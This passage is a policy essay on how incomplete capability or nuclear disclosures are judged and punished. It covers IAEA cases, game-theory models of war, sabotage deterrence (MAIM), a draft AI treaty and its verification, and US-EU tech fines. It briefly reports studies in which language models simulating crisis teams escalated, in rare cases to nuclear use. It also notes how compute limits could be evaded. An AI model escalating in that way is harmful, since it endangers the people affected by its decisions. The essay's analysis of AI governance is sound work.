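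On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board finally reported Iran to the UN Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Murphy (2026) notes in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that Iran had threatened to retaliate but didn't mention retaliation in its first reaction. Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

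By late November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of the highly enriched uranium is still at one site, but it can't check. Grossi told reporters he could not say where Iran's material was or what had happened to it.

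Iran's explanation has changed. In September its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The four Western governments reply, citing Grossi, that no technical obstacle remains. By November Iran was insisting on a wider political settlement first. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, a deputy foreign minister says inspectors will get no access until the war has permanently ended, and suspects the visits are really meant to measure how well American weapons worked. Najafi argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

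Iran's argument is obviously self-interested, but it has some basis. Revealing where its uranium is would also show its enemies where to strike, and two rounds of bombing have made that a real danger. Iran could equally be hiding the material to keep the option of building a weapon. Because either motive would explain its silence, the silence is weaker evidence of weapons intent than it was before June 2025. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 5 December that Iran wasn't considering leaving the NPT, according to Tiền Phong's *Thổ Nhĩ Kỳ cáo buộc Israel cản trở giải quyết bất đồng*.

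### Gaps that closed quietly

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had carried out undeclared nuclear experiments. The scientists had separated a little under a gram of plutonium in 1982 and used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The government was preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which was fuller than its earlier declarations, and officials said they had only just learned about the laser work. South Korea had earlier refused a request to visit the laser laboratories, and inspectors were already asking questions, so the disclosure was not entirely spontaneous.

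Inspectors then visited the laboratories, took samples and interviewed the scientists. In November the board called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were small and that the experiments didn't seem to have continued. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. By 2008 the agency had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

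This looks like Kaplow and Shavell's reduced penalty for self-reporting, but South Korea also had advantages that Iran lacked, including an alliance with the United States. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, later argued that the board should have found South Korea in non-compliance and that its leniency set a bad precedent. If he is right, South Korea's lenient treatment was partly the result of inconsistent enforcement, which Iran's diplomats have been able to cite ever since.

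South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and declared its stock of highly enriched uranium, but not what the uranium had been for. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked and gave them years of operating records from its enrichment plant, so they could estimate how much uranium the plant should have produced and compare that with the declaration. They found no sign that anything was missing. Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003. It is on NTI's list because the IAEA board reported it to the Security Council, but the board did so for information only and praised Libya's cooperation.

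In each of these cases, the government had already decided that it didn't want the weapons. It had little to lose by being open, so these quietly resolved cases can't show that a gentler response would have worked on North Korea or Syria. They do correct the impression that an incomplete declaration usually leads to a crisis. There are probably more such cases than anyone has counted, since agencies settle many smaller discrepancies in unpublished correspondence.

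### Judges, fixed responses and proof

| Case | Who judged the evidence | Response fixed in advance? | What could have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | IAEA staff, then the board | No | Samples from two waste sites and the reactor's fuel |
| Iraq | UN inspectors, then the US and British governments | The label of "material breach", but not its consequence | Records of destruction that Iraq hadn't properly kept |
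| Syria | OPCW staff, then member states | Coercive measures promised, but open to veto | Documents and sites that the government controlled |
| Iran, non-compliance | IAEA staff, then the board | A report to the Security Council, which the board delayed | A credible account of the old material |
| Iran, return of sanctions | France, Germany and the United Kingdom | Yes | Talks, access and an account of the enriched uranium |
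| South Korea | IAEA staff, then the board | No | Records, samples and interviews, which it supplied |

The inspectors were generally more careful than the governments that used their work. Blix wouldn't say that Iraq's missing chemicals existed, and Grossi wouldn't say that Iran was building a bomb. Politicians turned "we can't account for it" into "they have it", which was wrong about Iraq's stockpile. An AI regulator could face the same problem with a review like METR's in October, which found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but the risk probably low. An official who wanted to halt the models could quote only the finding about the evidence, and the company could quote only the finding about the risk. It would help if evaluators had to state separately what they had found, what they couldn't rule out and how likely they thought the danger was.

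Rules that fixed the response in advance still left room for discretion. The IAEA's board delayed a compulsory report for more than a year. Three European governments chose when to start an automatic process, and they moved faster because of the expiry date. The arrangement for Iraq was probably the most dangerous. The Security Council had agreed in advance what to call an omission but not what responses this would permit, so each government could claim that the Council had already approved the response it preferred. Drafters of AI rules could avoid this by defining the breach and the maximum response to it in the same clause.

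No state can prove that it has no hidden weapons, just as no developer can prove that its model has no hidden abilities. But how much either can prove depends heavily on records. South Africa's ledgers let inspectors reconstruct a plant's output, and South Korea's scientists could describe experiments from only four years earlier. Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence along with its weapons, and North Korea removed the fuel rods that could have supplied the evidence. A developer that keeps a complete log of its tests is in a better position than any of these states, because an inspector can compare the log with the developer's computing records. If the developer deletes its inconclusive runs, it may later be unable to show even a willing official that they were inconclusive.

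## Models and draft agreements for AI disputes between states

No treaty yet seems to require one state to tell another what its AI models can do, so nobody can observe how governments would respond to an incomplete report. The evidence consists of models from the study of war, draft agreements, a few simulated crises and a trade dispute between the United States and the European Union. Judging from the models of war, an incomplete report seems most dangerous when the reporting state refuses inspection and its rival can't tell whether that state is hiding a weapon or protecting a secret. Under the most detailed draft treaty, a state could attack a rival's data centres based on its own judgment of the evidence, and a council would review the attack afterwards.

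### Why hidden capability can lead to conflict

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Both would prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

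Now suppose B may have a secret AI system for cyberattacks that would cut A's chance of winning to 40 per cent. With the system, B would expect 50 from a war and would reject any smaller share. A can offer B 50, which B will accept either way, or 30, which B will accept only if it lacks the system. Offering 30 leaves A with 70 if B accepts and 30 if they fight. If A puts the chance that B has the system at one in four, offering 30 is worth 60 to A on average, while offering 50 is worth only 50. A therefore offers 30 and accepts a 25 per cent risk of war.

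B could try to prevent this by telling A about the system. But a state without one would make the same claim to get a better deal, so A has no reason to believe it. B could demonstrate the system, but then A might fix the flaws it exploits. In Fearon's account, private information causes wars when states also have an incentive to misrepresent it.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) studies states that can build up their power in secret. If a rival can see the build-up, the rival's threat to attack is enough to deter it. If the rival might miss it, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. The rival knows this, so it may attack on inconclusive evidence, and sometimes it attacks a state that isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also found that the more effective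 preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that isn't arming. A cheap, reliable way to disable data centres could therefore make mistaken attacks more common.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and a big power that may attack it. Refusing inspectors can protect the small power even if it is unarmed, because the big power can't be sure that an attack would be safe. Under some conditions this ambiguity replaces real weapons, since a state that can bluff has less need to pay for an arsenal. Forcing every state to reveal its AI capabilities might then push some weak states to acquire capabilities they had only hinted at having.

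In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give another innocent reason for refusal. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps a rival attack. If no arrangement does both, the two sides keep arming. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre's chips are doing may also learn how to cut its power or get into its network. Iran now makes a similar argument against revealing where its uranium is.

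Debs and Monteiro's model strongly supports transparency. The other two models show why honest states may resist it, so a refusal to be transparent is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

### One gap and four possible responses

In an invented example, A and B have agreed to limit the training of AI models. B's report leaves out three months of electricity records for one data centre, and A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B ran a prohibited project there. A successful project would cost A 100. A has four options:

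- **Do nothing** and accept the risk.
- **Impose sanctions**, which cost A 5 in lost trade and stop a project 30 per cent of the time.
- **Use force**, which costs A 40 through retaliation and stops a project 90 per cent of the time.
- **Inspect**, which costs 2 and finds an existing project 80 per cent of the time. A then uses force if it finds one and does nothing if it doesn't.

If q is the chance that B has a hidden project, A's expected losses are:

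- nothing: 100q
- sanctions: 5 + 70q
- force: 40 + 10q
- inspection: 2 + 60q

At 20 per cent, inspection is clearly the best choice. The difficulty starts if B refuses it. Suppose A believes that nine in ten violators would refuse, but only one in ten honest states. Bayes' rule then raises the chance of a hidden project to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If A believes instead that half of all honest states would refuse, to protect military secrets, the chance rises only to 31 per cent.

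| What A knows and believes | Chance of a project | Nothing | Sanctions | Force | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap alone | 20% | 20 | 19 | 42 | **14** |
| B refused, and honest states rarely do | 69% | 69 | 53 | **47** | Unavailable |
| B refused, and honest states often do | 31% | 31 | **27** | 43 | Unavailable |

*Expected losses to A, with the smallest in bold.*

B behaves identically in the last two rows, but A attacks in one and imposes sanctions in the other. Even where A attacks, about 31 in 100 attacks would hit a state that had complied. An inspection designed to protect secrets would help because honest states could accept it, but any remaining refusals would look more suspicious.

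The best choice also depends on how much A stands to lose. If a hidden project would mean a loss of 300 for A, force would be slightly better than sanctions even at a probability of 20 per cent, with an expected loss of 46 against 47. Inspection would be far better than either, with an expected loss of about 25. A government that expects advanced AI to determine the balance of power may therefore be willing to attack on thin evidence if it can't get inspectors in.

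### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states won't wait for proof before they act. If one state made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals would sabotage the project, and the prospect of sabotage should deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

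A state responds when it believes a rival's AI project poses an unacceptable risk, and each state judges the evidence for itself. The response can start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres. A state could also use the threat of sabotage to demand an inspection. No rule requires it to ask for missing information first or to allow time for an answer.

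The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has published one of the main critiques, *Refining MAIM*. The paper gives its author's views rather than those of the whole institute. It argues that the red lines are unclear and that states couldn't monitor them, and it doubts that sabotage would reliably stop a project. "Dominance" is an aim, so a large training run for a commercial product might look much the same from outside as one meant to overpower a rival.

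Arnold (2025) writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that progress is also harder to observe than the strategy assumes. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but a better training method may leave no visible sign. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that sabotage threats are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

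Better security at AI projects could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over an AI race, but warns that if projects become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, states would have only missile threats left. A dispute would then have no milder stage before those threats.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful task is to make those threats more stable. That prediction is plausible, but a government would still need a way to distinguish a hidden project from a badly documented one.

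States would also be tempted to skip other measures if sabotage involved only a small loss for them. In the example, suppose A could covertly disrupt B's data centre at a loss of 8 to itself, with a 60 per cent chance of stopping a project. If the chance that B had a project were 20 per cent, A's expected loss would be 16, compared with 19 from sanctions. If A couldn't inspect, it would choose sabotage even though B would be innocent four times out of five.

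### A draft treaty that authorises force

MIRI's alternative is a treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the US state laws, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

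The treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. These rules would let inspectors count chips and operations instead of arguing about what a model can do.

The draft has several triggers, with different judges.

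| Trigger | Who judges the evidence | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors can't be sure what a facility's chips are doing | The coalition's technical body | The chips must be switched off |
| Credible information about dangerous AI work at a site | An executive council, by consensus | An inspection, with access within 24 hours |
| A state raises a concern and the other state's answer doesn't resolve it | The executive council | If it finds a violation: more monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions or a recommendation to use force |
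| Credible evidence of prohibited work on superintelligence, or of an imminent attempt | The state that wants to act; the council reviews the action afterwards | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes |

The rule on switching off chips requires a pause when information is missing. The technical body only has to find that its methods can't provide enough assurance, not that the chips were misused. The owner loses the use of its chips until monitoring improves, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. But the rule works only at facilities the state has declared.

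When a report is ambiguous, the draft requires a state to acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and clarify the situation within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for clarification. If the answer isn't satisfactory, the state that complained can take the matter to the council or ask for an inspection.

#### Force may be easier to use than inspection

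The executive council would start with two members, the United States and China. Inspections need consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. If the United States suspected a hidden Chinese data centre and China refused an inspection, the treaty would still let the United States attack the site if it considered the evidence credible. Under the draft, force is a last resort after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies.

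The order of these powers seems backwards, since inspection was a much better option in the example. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. An AI treaty could copy that rule, although a council with only two members would need a different voting formula. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, which suggests that governments may hesitate to ask even when they have the right.

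Scher and colleagues include some limits on force. The attacking state would have to name its target publicly and state what would end the operation. It couldn't annex territory or try to change the other side's government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, and the council could punish an unnecessary one, though the attacker might be one of the council's two members.

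The promise not to retaliate looks hard to keep. A government that had complied with the treaty and then lost a data centre to a mistaken strike would face strong pressure at home to respond. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, but they argue that explicit rules strengthen deterrence and allow limits on how states use force.

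A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger groups of chips. Other states could still attack it afterwards if they had credible evidence of work on superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political support for such a treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building towards the full agreement. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. No government has adopted either draft.

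### What inspectors could check

Research on verification examines how to find out whether a state has broken an agreement, before any response. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods and gives a precedent and a way of evading each. A state can use some without its rival's consent, including satellite images, whistleblowers and measurements of energy use. Others require access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers, or special features in the chips.

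Outside measurements of energy use might settle the hypothetical dispute over B's missing electricity records. If the data centre had used little power, B probably hadn't trained a large model there. High power use would be less informative, because running existing models also takes a lot of electricity. Neither result would show what a model could do.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a harder case, in which a wealthy state makes a serious effort to cheat. It concludes that several imperfect mechanisms could work well together, but warns that training a model across many sites or with more efficient methods could make cheating much harder to detect.

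Fixed limits on computing become less effective as AI training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what had previously taken 27 times as many. A state could report every operation honestly and still build a model that the original limit was meant to prevent. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would therefore restrict some AI research as well as training.

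Both verification papers deal mainly with detection and leave the governments negotiating an agreement to decide who judges the findings and how to respond. Those decisions also affect which verification methods states will accept. A government may let inspectors into a data centre if the worst outcome is having to answer questions, but not if the inspectors could be gathering targets for a strike.

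### Simulated crises

Researchers have used role-playing games to study how people might behave in AI crises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024), draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about their robustness. Races between teams were destabilising, and cybersecurity was often crucial. The findings come from the facilitators' experience of running the game, not from a controlled comparison.

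In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the experts' teams. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and were significantly affected by changes in the scenario.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one language model control all eight imaginary countries in each run, with no human players. All five models they tested, which are now several generations old, showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

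None of these exercises was designed to test how players respond to an incomplete capability report. Even an exercise designed for that would prove little, because players don't suffer the consequences of a real war and the organisers decide what each side can know. A more useful exercise would give every team the same ambiguous gap in a report, but let only half of them offer a confidential inspection. Comparing the two groups would show whether the offer reduced escalation among those players, but not whether it would do so among real governments.

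### US threats over European fines

The United States and the European Union are already in dispute over the punishment of technology companies. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms. The fine consisted of €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers, according to Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026).

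President Trump responded the next day by threatening a "substantial TARIFF" and an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows US retaliation against unfair foreign trade practices. Three days earlier, US lawmakers had asked for an investigation of the EU's digital laws, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026). The conflict had been building for months. In The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026), French president Emmanuel Macron predicts that Washington will attack the EU over digital regulation.

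Google's fine was almost as large as the €900 million maximum that a provider with a turnover of €30 billion would face under the AI Act, though it had nothing to do with AI capabilities or a missing report. If the Commission opens the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg reported it was planning, a fine on that scale could provoke a similar response. Tariffs would hurt European exporters that had no part in the dispute.

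Fearon's argument applies to a state's resolve as well as to its weapons. Trump gains from sounding determined whether or not he intends to act, so the Commission can't learn much from his threats. Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats against trading partners and retreated from others. The Commission may start a trade war over one omitted test if it dismisses his threats, but if it takes them too seriously, companies will doubt that it would ever fine them.

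The investigation of the Google fine doesn't seem to have formally opened. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including up to 15 per cent on EU goods, or 20 per cent if talks or existing commitments are unsatisfactory. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) gives excess manufacturing capacity as the legal ground and says hearings start on 25 January 2027. These tariffs would largely replace earlier ones that the Supreme Court struck down, so they aren't good evidence of retaliation for the fine.

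The AI Office could lower the risk of a dispute by demanding the missing result or evaluating the model itself before it seeks a fine. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and that charge would be harder to make about a request for test records than about a fine. An evaluation might still cause a dispute if it required a US company to hand over a model's weights.

### The Manchester Compact and the Technology Stability Board

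Two American allies have proposed international arrangements for AI, but neither arrangement is in place yet. On 30 November British prime minister Andy Burnham called for a Manchester Compact, which he hopes to agree at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists its four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. The proposal includes no penalty for a developer or state that withholds information.

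Britain has already run into the limits of voluntary access. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the country's AI Security Institute, according to *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* in The Business Times. Getting the major powers to agree would be harder. Hornung (2026) reports in *Burnham* that Burnham, asked whether Britain could bring the United States and China together on supervising AI, said it "feels challenging".

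Canada wants a Technology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he called the need urgent but didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the board would definitely go ahead (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). If the board could only make recommendations, it would have to rely on its members to act when a test was missing.

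Canada was one of 20 countries that issued a joint statement at the United Nations on 22 September. They want states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Under this proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting. That is mild enough for many governments to accept, and it would let them ask questions before anyone imposed sanctions.

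On the same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. American companies build most of the strongest models, so the proposed institution would struggle to find out when one had crossed a threshold. A developer could prevent the meeting by leaving a worrying test out of its report.
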